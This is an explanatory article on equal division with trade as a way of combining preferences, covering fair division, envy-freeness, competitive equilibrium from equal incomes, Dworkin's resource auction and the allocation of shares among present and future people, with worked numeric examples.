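# Equal division and trade as a way of combining people's preferences

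## What the method is and what it promises

Equal division with trade is a method for combining many people's preferences into one outcome. It applies when a group holds resources in common, such as an inheritance or a tract of land, and its members disagree about how to use them. If they vote, the majority decides what happens to everything. If they ask a planner to find the use that does the most total good, the planner has to weigh one person's gain against another's. Under equal division with trade, the members split the resources equally and each decides what to do with their own share, so they can leave much of their disagreement unsettled.

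The method has three steps. First, everyone receives the same fraction of every resource. This division is called the equal split, and each person is the owner of the part they receive, called their share. Second, each share goes to the use its owner would most like. For example, one heir grows vegetables on his strip of land, and another builds a workshop on hers. Third, the owners trade by exchanging parts of their shares or agreeing on how to use them. The order is logical more than chronological, since it would make little sense to build a workshop and then trade away the land under it. The second step mainly sets the fallback point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Here, that is the best each owner can do with an equal share and no help from anyone.

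Mathematicians, economists and philosophers each contributed part of the method. In the 1940s the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus asked how to extend the children's rule for sharing a cake, in which one child cuts and the other chooses, to more than two people. His colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster found a procedure by which each of *n* people can secure a piece worth at least 1/*n* of the cake by their own measure, and Steinhaus published it in 1948. In 1967 the economist Duncan Foley proposed a more demanding test, envy-freeness, which a division passes if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. The economist Hal Varian showed in 1974 how a market in which everyone has the same budget can pass that test without waste. In the result, which economists call a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, prices are set so that everything sells exactly once when each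 person buys what they like best within their budget. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin brought the idea into political philosophy in 1981 with a story about shipwreck survivors who bid for an island's resources with equal stocks of clamshells.

Steinhaus and his successors looked for clever ways to divide things, whereas equal division with trade starts with about the crudest division possible and relies on trade to correct its flaws.

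### Preferences and utilities

A person's preferences rank outcomes. Ann would rather have a house than a boat, and a boat than nothing. This ranking does not determine how she would choose between gambles, so economists use those choices to assign numbers to the outcomes. They assign 0 to nothing and 1 to the house. If Ann finds the boat exactly as good as a lottery with a 40% chance of the house and a 60% chance of nothing, the boat gets 0.4. These numbers are called her utilities. They summarize her choices, in that she prefers whichever of two gambles has the higher average utility.

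The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, however. Anyone could add a constant to all of Ann's utilities, or multiply them all by the same positive number, and the new figures would describe the same choices. So if an outcome has utility 5 for Ann and 50 for Ben, that does not mean Ben gets more out of it.

This matters when someone adds up utilities. Ruta Mehta's lecture slides for a University of Illinois course, *Fair Division of Divisibles via Competitive Equilibrium*, give an example with three goods. The first person values them at 3, 2 and 2, and the second at 20, 20 and 30. The sum of utilities is highest, at 70, when the second person gets everything. Dividing the second person's numbers by ten changes none of that person's preferences, but the highest sum then comes from giving the first good to the first person and the third good to the second. They can halve the middle one.

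People compare one another's gains and losses, and a method can too if it adds an assumption, such as that the distance between a person's best and worst outcomes counts the same for everyone. Such assumptions are open to dispute. Equal division with trade does not need one, because its central test compares each person's outcome only with another outcome for the same person.

### Two people and two goods

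Suppose Ann and Ben must divide one unit of good X and one unit of good Y, which they can cut as finely as they like. Ann values all of X at 8 and all of Y at 2. Ben values them at 6 and 4. A fraction of a good is worth that fraction of its full value, so half of X is worth 4 to Ann. The value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts. Gavrilovich, Moulin and colleagues use this setting of divisible goods and additive utilities, with the example of a divorcing couple dividing their assets.

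Each person's figures for the whole stock add up to 10. This is a convention and doesn't imply that Ann and Ben would enjoy the whole stock equally. If Ben's figures were 600 and 400, he would accept and refuse exactly the same swaps.

Under the equal split, Ann and Ben each hold half of X and half of Y. Ann's share is worth 4 + 1 = 5 to her, and Ben's is worth 3 + 2 = 5 to him. But a unit of Y is worth a quarter of a unit of X to Ann (2 divided by 8) and two thirds of a unit of X to Ben (4 divided by 6). If a unit of Y is exchanged for any amount of X between a quarter and two thirds of a unit, both gain when Ann trades some of her Y for some of Ben's X.

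Suppose Ann gives Ben her half-unit of Y in return for 0.2 units of X. She now holds 0.7 units of X, worth 5.6 to her. Ben holds 0.3 units of X and all of Y, worth 1.8 + 4 = 5.8 to him. The swap is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The outcome is also efficient, meaning that no further Pareto improvement is possible. Ann has no Y left to trade, and Ben would want at least two thirds of a unit of X for each unit of Y he gave back, while Ann would give at most a quarter.

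There are many efficient outcomes that both people prefer to the equal split, since Ann could have asked for more X or accepted less. The table gives the limits.

| Outcome | Ann holds | Ben holds | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0.5 X, 0.5 Y | 0.5 X, 0.5 Y | 5 | 5 |
| Swap for 0.2 X | 0.7 X | 0.3 X, 1 Y | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Ben takes the whole gain (0.125 X) | 0.625 X | 0.375 X, 1 Y | 5 | 6.25 |
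| Ann takes the whole gain (0.333 X) | 0.833 X | 0.167 X, 1 Y | 6.67 | 5 |

Something has to select a point between the last two rows, whether haggling or a market price.

The gain comes entirely from the difference between the two people's preferences. If Ben also valued the goods at 8 and 2, no swap could help both, and the equal split would already be efficient. If Ann wanted only X and Ben only Y, a single exchange would take each of them from 5 to the full 10. Disagreement therefore helps when people use goods separately. It is less clear that it helps when they must share a single result, as with a public good, which benefits many people at once, whoever pays for it. For example, Ann and Ben cannot each have a shared flood barrier built to the height they prefer.

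Efficiency and freedom from envy are each weak requirements on their own. If Ben gets all of X and all of Y, the outcome is efficient, because any change would make him worse off. If nobody gets anything, a case that Mehta includes, nobody envies anyone.

### The equal-split guarantee

The method guarantees that nobody ends up worse off, by their own preferences, than they would be with an equal split and no trade. This equal-split guarantee holds if people care only about their own shares and trade is voluntary.

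Everyone starts with an equal share. Since people care only about their own shares, deals between others can't make that starting share worth less to them. Trade is voluntary, so everyone can refuse every offer and keep what they have. They will therefore accept only deals that leave them at least as well off by their own preferences.

(A person who misjudges a deal can still come to regret it. The argument assumes that people know what they are getting.)

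We can infer little from the guarantee about how people fare relative to one another, as an example with three people shows. Cal joins Ann and Ben, and has the same values as Ben, 6 for X and 4 for Y. An equal split gives each person a third of each good, which they value at 3⅓ in total. Ann then sells her third of Y to Ben for a sixth of a unit of X. Her share is now worth 4 to her and Ben's is worth 3⅔ to him, while Cal still has a share worth 3⅓. Nobody is worse off, but Cal would value Ben's share at 3⅔, and so envies Ben only because Ben traded with Ann first. Voluntary trade from equal shares therefore does not produce an envy-free division without something more, such as one set of prices open to all.

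*Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (2025), a paper on how much work it takes to mediate such divisions, illustrates the same gap with a cake for a million people. One task is to give each person a serving they value at a millionth of the cake or more, and a further task is to ensure that nobody prefers any of the other 999,999 servings to their own.

The reverse implication does hold, at least for values that add up as Ann's and Ben's do. Mehta gives the proof. If Cal envies nobody, Cal's own share is worth at least as much to Cal as each of the *n* shares. Adding up these *n* comparisons shows that *n* times the value of Cal's share is at least the value of the whole stock. Cal's share is therefore worth at least 1/*n* of the total, which is exactly what the equal split is worth when values are linear.

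When values are not linear, an equal share can be worth more or less to a person than 1/*n* of the total value. Suppose a household and a mill owner divide a water supply equally. The household may get nine tenths of the benefit from the first half of the water, because it drinks and washes with that half and fills a pond with the rest. The equal split then guarantees it 9 out of 10, much better than the 5 it would get from a promise of 1/*n* of the total value. The mill needs the full flow to turn its wheel and may get nothing from half. Its owner is then guaranteed nothing of value, and the outcome depends on whether the household will sell. How well the guarantee protects a person therefore depends on how much of what they want they can achieve with an equal share.

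Both conditions exclude common cases. Many people hold external preferences, which are about other people's lives or shares rather than their own. For example, a parent wants a child to do well, and a conservationist wants the forest on a neighbour's land to stay. An external preference can be a reason to trade. If the conservationist pays the neighbour to leave the trees standing, that is a moral trade, an exchange in which at least one party trades to make the world better by its own values. But some external preferences are negative-sum, or spiteful, meaning that the holder counts other people's gains as losses. A punitive preference is a negative-sum preference aimed at particular people who, in the holder's view, deserve to fare badly. If Ben resents Ann, her sale of Y to Cal may leave him worse off than the equal split did, and he cannot refuse a deal he is not part of.

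Ben's agreement to a trade is voluntary only if he can turn Ann down and still use his half of X and half of Y undisturbed. If she can burn his half whenever he says no, his fallback is worse than the equal split, and the argument for the guarantee fails.

### A lower bound on combining values

In 2010, in an online discussion of how a very powerful AI might serve everyone's preferences, one participant applied the method to the whole universe. Each person would get an equal part, arranged to suit their preferences. Trade between the parts would also give some weight to people's wishes about how others arrange theirs. The participant called this an obvious lower bound for the problem of combining values, and expected it to be a great improvement on the status quo even if people's values had little in common.

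Calling equal division and trade a lower bound means that the best way of combining people's values is at least as good, and leaves open how much better it might be. This is a modest claim only if "good" has a clear meaning. Judged by each person's own preferences, an alternative is clearly better when it is a Pareto improvement on the divided universe. But if a rule raises some total while leaving a few people worse off than under their equal split, it can't be ranked above or below the bound until someone defends a way of comparing the gains with the losses, and equal division was supposed to avoid that difficulty.

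The claim about the status quo does not follow from the equal-split guarantee. The baseline for that guarantee is an equal fraction of everything, and some people now have more than that, or care about things that an equal division would give to others. Replies in the same discussion raised the cases of altruists outnumbered by selfish people and of people whose main wish is to see others punished.

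People could also start from equal chances of deciding everything, instead of equal parts of the universe. A random dictator rule draws one person by lot and does what that person wants with everything. In the two-person example, Ann and Ben each have an even chance of 10 or 0, an average of 5, which is also what the equal split is worth to them. If people may bargain before the draw, the lottery can serve as a fallback point, as equal shares do. With the water supply, the two starting points differ. The household would much rather have half the water for certain, while the mill owner, who cannot use half a river, would rather draw lots for all of it.

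## What is divided, among whom, and in what shares

Before dividing anything equally, a group has to decide what goes into the pool, who is entitled to a share, and what makes two shares equal. People who agree on equal division can still disagree about all three, and the answers make a large difference to what each person gets.

### Equal fractions, equal budgets and equal chances

Ann and Ben could each take half of X and half of Y. They could also receive equal budgets of artificial money and bid for the goods, or toss a coin to decide who gets both. Given their values, the equal split is worth 5 to each of them, and so is the coin toss on average.

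This tie holds only if half as much of a good is worth exactly half as much. Suppose Ann's utility is the square root of her figures, so that each addition to her share matters less than the one before. The whole stock then gives her a utility of 3.16 and half of it gives her 2.24, while the coin toss averages 1.58. A guaranteed share worth 2.5 on the old scale would also give her 1.58, so she would give up as much as half of her equal share to avoid the toss. Economists call people like this risk-averse. The gap widens as the group grows: if a million people all have Ann's square-root utility, an equal share gives its owner a thousand times as much utility as a one-in-a-million chance of everything. People like the mill owner would still rather draw lots.

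Equal budgets let people concentrate their spending on the goods they care about, at prices that adjust until everything sells. When the goods are indivisible, there may be no such prices. *Competitive Equilibria with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets*, by Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, gives the example of a single indivisible good and two people, here called Ann and Ben, who each have a budget of 1. At any price up to 1 both want to buy the good, and at any higher price neither can. Raising Ann's budget to 1.01 solves the problem, because at a price of 1.005 she is the only buyer. But then a one percent difference in budgets decides who gets the good. To treat Ann and Ben equally, the group would have to draw lots for the extra 0.01, which gives them equal chances of getting the good.

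### Choosing in random order

A group that shares out houses, jobs or school places can draw an order by lot and let each person in turn take their favourite of what remains. Or it can hand out the objects at random, one to each person, and let people trade.

*A General Equivalence Theorem for Allocation of Indivisible Objects* (Carroll, 2013) describes a standard procedure for the trading, called top trading cycles. Everyone points to the owner of the object they like best. At least one loop must form, and each person in it takes the object of the person they pointed to and leaves. Someone who already owns their favourite points to themselves and leaves with it. The others repeat the process with the remaining objects until everyone has left.

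Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez (1998) proved in *Random Serial Dictatorship and the Core from Random Endowments* that each outcome has the same probability whether people choose in random order or trade from random ownership. We can check this with preferences that Carroll uses. From best to worst, Ann ranks three houses 1, 2, 3, Ben ranks them 3, 2, 1, and Cal ranks them 3, 1, 2. If Ann starts with house 2, Ben with house 1 and Cal with house 3, Cal keeps house 3. Of the two houses left, Ann prefers Ben's and Ben prefers Ann's, so they swap. The table lists all six orders of choice and all six ways of handing out the houses, with Ann's house first, then Ben's, then Cal's.

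| Final houses | Orders of choice that lead there | Starting houses that lead there | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Ann–Cal–Ben; Cal–Ann–Ben; Cal–Ben–Ann | 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; 3, 2, 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | Ann–Ben–Cal; Ben–Ann–Cal | 1, 3, 2; 3, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Ben–Cal–Ann | 2, 3, 1 | 1/6 |

The match holds for any number of people with strict preferences. Dodda and Shakya (2026), in *Inverting Top Trading Cycles*, use it to find the probability of an outcome when people choose in random order, by counting the starting assignments that lead to it. Carroll extended the theorem to cases where each object has its own list of who has first claim to it. As long as lots decide which person fills which place on the lists, the probabilities are still the same as when people choose in random order.

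The economist Manea writes that Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez argued their result justifies the wide use of random order in practice. The result also supports trade from equal starting positions, since people who dislike markets and would rather take turns get the same chances either way. However, the theorem applies only when each person receives one object and nobody can pay anyone else. It doesn't make a random dictator equivalent to trade from an equal split, because a random dictator takes all three houses. The equality also exists only before the draw. In the bottom row, Ann has her second choice and envies Cal, who has her first choice.

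### Talents and disabilities

Dworkin's shipwreck survivors bid with their clamshells for what they find on the island. An auctioneer adjusts the prices until every lot has exactly one buyer. The result should be envy-free, or pass what Dworkin calls the envy test. Brown (2010) explains in *The Slavery of the Not So Talented* that once people start to work, the test also takes account of their effort. A survivor who would like her neighbour's harvest, but not if she had to do the digging that went into it, does not envy her neighbour under this test.

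But the survivors also bring their own bodies and skills, which are unequal. Arneson (1989) describes two people, Smith and Jones, who have similar tastes and abilities except that Smith has a severe handicap, which expensive crutches would relieve. If they receive equal resources, Smith must spend most of his on crutches, while Jones can spend his on whatever he wants.

One remedy would be to count abilities as resources and auction them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dworkin's character Adrian can grow 90 baskets of vegetables a year and his character Claude can grow 30. Leaving land aside, their labour is worth 120 baskets, so each has enough clamshells to buy labour worth 60. Claude can buy all of his own time for 30 and a third of Adrian's for another 30. He can then do no work and still receive 30 baskets. Adrian can buy only two thirds of his own time. He must farm for Claude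 during the rest, and he will have nothing to eat if he spends his own two thirds writing poetry.

Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented, and kept talents out of the auction. Claude may then envy Adrian's talents, but if talents are auctioned, Adrian may envy Claude. *Compensation and Responsibility* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet 2006) recounts that the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler had already found a similar problem in 1974. When people with unequal skills produce things, there may be no outcome that is both efficient and envy-free.

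Some philosophers think Dworkin gave up on the labour auction too quickly. He holds people responsible for their expensive tastes, so someone who wants to live in the best neighbourhood must pay what the place is worth to others. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Labor Markets* (2017), a set of course notes, raises the question of why people shouldn't also pay for choosing a career in which they contribute less than they could. Christofidis (2004), in *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources*, denies that the auction would enslave the talented or make them envy the untalented. Brown replies on Dworkin's behalf that people have a right to enough liberty to shape their own lives, including a choice of occupation with decent pay and leisure.

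The auction also weakens the equal-split guarantee. If Claude owns a third of Adrian's year, Adrian can refuse every trade and still have to work for Claude.

Dworkin's own remedy is hypothetical insurance. He asks how much cover people would buy if they had equal money and knew how common a disability was, but not who would have it. The average policy then determines how much disabled people receive, and taxes replace the premiums. He treats low earning power similarly. Premiums rise with actual income, so a gifted person who chooses a low-paid job pays a low premium.

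The payouts, however, depend on what a person could earn. In Brown's example, Jane and John both insure at the thirtieth percentile of income. Jane could earn at the eightieth. Under the rates Brown assumes, she would then pay 75% of her income, but only 25% if she worked part-time and earned at the thirtieth. John can just reach the thirtieth percentile by working full-time at his most valuable skill. If he takes a job he likes better for less pay, he falls below the insured level but receives nothing, because he could have earned more. Insurance thus gives Jane, but not John, the choice of occupation that Dworkin wanted to protect.

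Williams and Otsuka, in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, disagree about whether fair insurance is enough for equality. Otsuka points out that a person who goes blind and collects a partial payout may still envy people who can see. On his view, equality of resources requires removing that envy, even if doing so leaves everyone in misery. Williams sides with Dworkin, who held that people should face the same risks, but that equality doesn't require the same results once some of them have been unlucky. The disagreement resembles the one about random order, where people have equal chances but end up with unequal houses. Another weakness of insurance is that nobody actually bought the policy. Pomona College (2022) raises this objection and adds that the average policy might pay too little to meet a disabled person's needs.

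Even a group that wants to compensate people fully has to decide how much an extra need is worth. Fleurbaey and Maniquet describe people whose welfare is *xz* + *y*, where *x* is the resource they receive, *y* is a personal endowment such as social background, and *z* is how much welfare they get from each unit of the resource. Among people with a *z* of 1, those with a *y* of 1 need 2 more units than those with a *y* of 3 to be equally well off. Among people with a *z* of 3, they need only two thirds of a unit more. Full compensation therefore gives different amounts to people with the same disadvantage, and less to those who make better use of the resource. This is hard to defend if *z* reflects effort or taste, for which many people think individuals should be responsible.

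A group can avoid these calculations by dividing only external resources and treating each person's abilities as their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* calls this common ownership and associates it with the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne. In its simplest version, which is also the plainest form of equal division with trade, everyone starts with the same amount of land and all later dealings are voluntary. Smith gets nothing extra for his crutches. The group could pay for them out of the pool before splitting the rest, but it would then have to list the needs that qualify.

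### Who gets a share

The simplest list of owners is everyone alive at the time of the division. In a discussion of the essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, one commenter favoured treating all humans equally at the outset, partly because this is simple and less likely to cause controversy. Under this rule, animals and people not yet born have no shares, and how they fare depends on what the owners want for them.

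An animal can't negotiate, so a trustee would have to manage its share and judge what it wants. Equal shares per head would also give nearly everything to the most numerous species. Animals without shares still benefit from owners who care about them. Someone who wants hens to live well can keep hers well and pay other owners to do the same, but she may not be able to pay them all.

Future people pose a different problem, because present people influence how many there will be. Giving each new person an equal share rewards whoever creates the most people. The effect is clearest if people can make copies of themselves that share their preferences.

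Suppose ten owners hold 10% each. One of them makes ninety copies of himself, and the group then redivides everything equally, so that each of the hundred people has 1%. The copier and his copies now hold 91% and want the same things done with it, while the other nine owners have gone from 90% to 9%. Each of the nine has lost nine tenths of his share without agreeing to any trade, which breaks the equal-split guarantee.

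The others then have an incentive to make copies too. If all ten owners make ninety copies each, there are 910 people, and each owner's group is back at 10%, so adding 900 people has left the shares unchanged. The same incentive applies to having large families, though it works more slowly.

The usual answer is to divide once, among the people now alive. The copier and his ninety copies then split his original 10%, getting about 0.11% each, and the other nine owners keep what they had. People can use their own shares to make new people, but doing so gives nobody a claim on anyone else's share. The rule also works if people can merge, since two owners who become one person keep both shares, whereas a recount would leave them with one.

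The people who come later are worse off. Each copy has a ninety-first of what each of the other nine owners has, though it had no choice in the matter. Later generations depend on gifts, inheritance and whatever they can earn from people who already own everything. Critics object that this makes the first owners oligarchs over everyone who follows and locks in one generation's values.

Defenders reply that most people care about their descendants and can provide for them. They add that the division needs consent only from people who already exist. How much an owner can give depends on how much there is to divide. If people could eventually reach 10²¹ stars, an equal split among ten billion people would give each a hundred billion, and even a small gift from such a share could support a great many people.

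Still, newcomers may be left with little even if most owners in every generation are generous. Suppose that in each generation, the holders of nine tenths of the resources still open to newcomers pass them on, while the holders of the other tenth lock theirs up for good. About 35% of the original amount is still open after ten generations, and about 10% after twenty-two.

*For The People Who Are Still Alive*, an essay on population ethics, argues for putting existing people first because reality is so large that a person we decide not to create here will exist somewhere else anyway. The physics behind this is disputed. Even if it is right, it affects only whether we should create someone, and a person who already exists can still ask for a fair share.

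A compromise is to require creators to give new people part of their own shares. If each new person had to receive at least a hundredth of their creator's original share, the man with ninety copies would be left with at most a tenth of what he began with. This discourages copying without taking anything from the other owners. It also guarantees new people something, but the first owners decide how much.

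### Existing wealth

Some of what the group might divide already belongs to someone. The group can pool everything and start again, divide only what nobody owns yet, or give larger shares to people who are already rich. In each case, people can trade afterward. Babaioff and colleagues show that for two people who, like Ann and Ben, value a bundle at the sum of its items' values, every efficient allocation of indivisible goods is a competitive equilibrium for some pair of budgets. The group therefore can't use efficiency to decide whether to make the budgets equal.

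The case for counting wealth is strongest when people have it because they chose to spend less. Someone who saved half her wages for thirty years, and let others invest the money, seems to have a better claim to it than a neighbour who earned the same and spent it all. Under Robert Nozick's theory, people can be entitled to more than their savings. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a distribution of land is just if people rightfully took what nobody owned and all later transfers were voluntary. On that view, pooling such holdings is unjust however evenly the group then divides them. Pooling would also leave some people much poorer than they are now.

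But wealth is a bad measure of thrift. People also get rich by inheriting, winning lotteries and stealing, and a rule based on wealth treats them the same as people who saved. It doesn't even reward saving consistently. Someone who earns 1,000 a month and saves 100 gives up a tenth of her income, while someone who earns 10,000 gives up only a hundredth of his to save the same amount. A rule meant to reward sacrifice would give her more than him.

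Dworkin thought the island auction would have no appeal if the survivors started with unequal numbers of clamshells, which serve as its money. Yet he would let people inherit some wealth, after a steep tax modelled on hypothetical insurance. Otsuka thinks these two views are inconsistent. If inherited inequality is acceptable because people could have insured against it, then handing out unequal numbers of clamshells at random should also be acceptable if people could have insured against that.

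Exempting existing property from the division matters less when the pool is larger. A group dividing the stars can let people keep what they own on Earth with almost no loss to anyone else. If the group is dividing the Earth, existing property makes up much of the pool, and exempting it would leave most of the present inequality in place.

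## Trading at prices from equal shares

Haggling from equal shares leaves open how people split the gains, and someone may envy a deal that others struck first. Both problems disappear if everyone trades at a single set of prices at which everything sells. For goods that can be divided, such prices exist under fairly mild conditions, and they usually single out one outcome. In the running example, that outcome gives the whole gain to Ann.

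### The equilibrium

Suppose *n* people divide several goods, with one unit of each. Each person has a budget of 1 in artificial money, which is worthless once trading is over. A competitive equilibrium from equal incomes consists of a price *p*ⱼ for each good *j* and an amount *x*ᵢⱼ of each good for each person *i*, such that

- each person's share costs at most 1 (the sum of *p*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ over all goods is no more than 1), and there is no other share costing at most 1 that they like better;
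- for each good, the amounts *x*ᵢⱼ add up to exactly 1.

The equilibrium can be defined without giving people money. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) defines it both with budgets of 1 and as trade among people who each start with an equal share of the total supply. In the trading version, people sell what they hold at the going prices and spend the proceeds. Since they all start with the same things, they all have the same income at any prices.

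When values add up, as Ann's and Ben's do, it is easy to work out what someone will buy. A buyer divides the value of each good by its price and spends only on the goods with the highest result (Garg and Mehta 2020, *Fair Division*).

Ann values X at 8 and Y at 2, so she buys only X as long as it costs less than 4 times as much as Y. Ben values them at 6 and 4, so he switches from X to Y once X costs more than 1.5 times as much as Y. Both spend their whole budgets of 1, so the two prices must add up to 2. If X costs less than 1.5 times as much as Y, both people want only X, and Y goes unsold. If X costs between 1.5 and 4 times as much, Ann spends her whole budget on X and Ben spends his on Y, so each good would have to cost 1, which contradicts X costing more than Y. If X costs at least 4 times as much, Ben alone wants more Y than there is. The ratio must therefore be exactly 1.5, which gives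 prices of 1.2 for X and 0.8 for Y.

At these prices, Ann buys 5/6 of X, worth 6.67 to her. Ben gets 5 units of value per unit of money from either good, so he is content to buy the remaining 1/6 of X for 0.2 and all of Y for 0.8. His share is worth 1 + 4 = 5 to him.

That is no more than the equal split gave him, so Ann takes the whole gain, which the equal-split guarantee permits. Ben has no reason to refuse the trade, but no reason to want it either. (He could move the price in his favour by exaggerating how much he likes X.)

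Ben gains nothing because he buys both goods. Anyone who buys some of every good must get the same value per unit of money from each. The equal split also costs 1, so it is worth exactly as much to that person as the share they buy. Ann gains because she can spend everything on the good that gives her more value per unit of money.

Who gains also depends on how many people want what. The table adds either Cal, who has Ben's values, or Dora, who has Ann's.

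| Group | Price of X | Price of Y | Worth to Ann (and Dora) | Worth to Ben (and Cal) | Equal split worth to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben | 1.2 | 0.8 | 6.67 | 5 | 5 |
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 1.8 | 1.2 | 4.44 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Ann, Dora, Ben | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |

Cal no longer envies Ben, because both can sell X to Ann at the same price, but neither gains from the sale. When Dora joins instead of Cal, she and Ann compete for X and push up its price until Ben can sell all of his. Ann and Dora each end up with half of X, Ben has all of Y, and all three gain.

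The gains can be very unequal in larger groups. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) describes a group in which all but one person want only one good each, no two of them want the same one, and the last person likes all the goods equally. With five people and four goods, every good costs 1.25. Each of the first four people buys 4/5 of the good they want, four times what they had under the equal split. The fifth person still gets a fifth of every good.

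Bogomolnaia and colleagues count this as a weakness of the equilibrium and explain that it happens because the four specialists together own 4/5 of every good, so they can reach the same result by trading without the fifth person. Rewarding flexibility more would require a different rule for sharing gains, which would have to take something from people who could manage on their own.

### Why it is efficient, envy-free and no worse than the equal split

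The proofs are short, and each relies on a different assumption.

The division reached by trading is efficient, meaning that no other division would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose there were one. Anyone better off under it must have a new share that costs more than 1, since otherwise they would have bought it. Everyone else's new share must cost at least 1, since otherwise they could have bought it and spent the remaining money on more goods. The new shares therefore cost more than *n* in total. But they consist of the same goods as before, which cost *n*, so no such division exists.

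This proof assumes that people can always use a little more of something. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) shows what can go wrong if they can't. In its example, one person values X at 6 and Y at 2, while the other has no use for X and dislikes Y. If X is priced at 1.5 and Y at 0.5, the second person might spend his budget on two thirds of X because he has no other use for the money. The first person can then buy only a third of X and all of Y, although she would have liked the rest of X. The paper excludes such cases by requiring people to spend no more than they need to for the satisfaction they get.

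*Freedom from envy.* Ben's share costs at most 1, so Ann could have bought it. She bought hers instead, so she doesn't prefer his. This argument requires everyone to have the same budget and face the same prices, but it doesn't require their preferences to take any particular form. It holds even when the goods are indivisible, provided an equilibrium exists.

*The equal-split guarantee.* Each share costs at most 1, so all the goods together cost at most *n*, and an *n*th of every good costs at most 1. Everyone can therefore afford the equal split, and anyone who buys something else likes it at least as much. The goods must be divisible, or nobody could buy an *n*th of each. Unlike Mehta's proof, which starts from freedom from envy, this argument also works when half of a good is not worth half as much as the whole.

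All three proofs assume that people care only about their own shares and that an equilibrium exists. The mill owner is a problem for the second assumption. Suppose he and the household have only a river to divide. If the river costs 1 or less, both want all of it. If it costs more than 1, neither can afford all of it, and the mill owner has no reason to buy only part, so some of the water goes unsold. The market clears only if he wastes his money on water that won't turn his wheel. Bogomolnaia and colleagues' 2017 paper proves that an equilibrium exists if utilities are continuous, have no increasing returns like the mill's, and double whenever a share doubles.

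The same paper extends the guarantee from individuals to groups. No group can withdraw with its members' equal shares and divide them so that every member is better off than in the equilibrium. But a group can sometimes make one member better off without making its other members worse off. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal divide a single good that Cal dislikes. In equilibrium, Ann and Ben get half each. If Cal had given his third to Ann, she would have had two thirds. Cal doesn't mind either way, because there is nothing else for him to buy. He gets nothing in return for giving up a share he was entitled to.

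### Finding the prices

In 1959, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed how to find the equilibrium without searching through prices. Their program chooses the division that maximizes

log *u*₁ + log *u*₂ + … + log *u*ₙ,

where *u*ᵢ is the value of person *i*'s share to that person. The only constraints are that the group cannot hand out more than one unit of any good, or a negative amount of it. Maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing the product of the utilities. In the running example, the equilibrium gives a product of 6.67 × 5 = 33.3. Ann's earlier swap for 0.2 units of X gives 5.6 × 5.8 = 32.5, and the equal split gives 25.

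The price of a good comes from the constraint on its supply. It is the rate at which the best achievable sum would rise if there were slightly more of that good. Garg and Mehta show that, at the maximum, a good's value to a person divided by the value of that person's whole share is at most the good's price, and equals it if the person holds any of the good. Ann and Ben both hold some X, so its price equals both Ann's ratio, 8/6.67 = 1.2, and Ben's, 6/5 = 1.2. Only Ben holds Y, so its price is his ratio, 4/5 = 0.8. Ann's ratio for Y is lower, at 2/6.67 = 0.3.

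These conditions also imply equal budgets. If we multiply each of Ann's ratios by the amount of that good she holds and add the results, we get the value of her share divided by itself, which is 1. For every good she holds, the ratio equals the price, so this sum is also the cost of her share. The same argument applies to everyone, so each person's share costs 1, even though money does not appear in the program.

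Adding logarithms doesn't require the comparisons between people's gains that equal division was supposed to avoid. If we multiply all of Ben's figures by 100, every possible product rises a hundredfold, so the same division still has the highest. With a plain sum of utilities, the same change could make a different division come out highest. If a group wants to give some people larger budgets, for instance to recognize existing wealth, it can multiply each logarithm by that person's budget and maximize the new sum.

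The program gives the equilibrium for utilities that are continuous, have no increasing returns, and double when the share doubles. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that these include additive utilities like Ann's and those of someone who needs goods in fixed proportions, such as a baker who uses flour and eggs. For all of these, each person's utility is the same in every equilibrium. With additive values, finding more of a good never makes anyone worse off, so nobody has a reason to hide or destroy it.

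The household's values fall outside this class, because doubling its water doesn't double the benefit. One can still maximize the product of utilities, but the result may not be an equilibrium.

A group can also search for the prices directly. In the procedure that Mehta describes, an auctioneer raises the price of any good that people want more of than there is. For Ann and Ben, it could go like this:

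1. The auctioneer starts at a price low enough for everyone to want more than there is, say 0.5 for each good. Ann and Ben both want only X, and together they ask for four units of it.
2. She raises the price of X and leaves Y alone. When X reaches 0.75, Ben becomes indifferent between the two goods.
3. She lets Ben divide his money between X and Y in whatever way fits the supply. There is still too much money for the goods. If she raised only the price of X, Ben would switch entirely to Y and ask for two units, so she now raises both prices and keeps them in the ratio of 3 to 2.
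4. At 1.2 and 0.8, the goods cost exactly the 2 that Ann and Ben have to spend. Ann takes 5/6 of X, Ben takes everything else, and the auctioneer stops.

In the third step, an auctioneer who raised prices in fixed increments and ignored ties would go past the equilibrium, because Ben's demand jumps from all X to all Y as the price ratio passes 1.5. Mehta states that the process converges if raising the price of one good never lowers demand for another. Additive values meet this condition, but the baker's preferences don't, because the baker buys fewer eggs when flour becomes expensive.

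For additive values, computers can find the exact equilibrium quickly even in large groups, since the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of people and goods. For values like the household's, where each good is worth a certain amount per unit up to some limit and less after that, finding an equilibrium is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. These problems always have a solution, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) review these results in *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete*.

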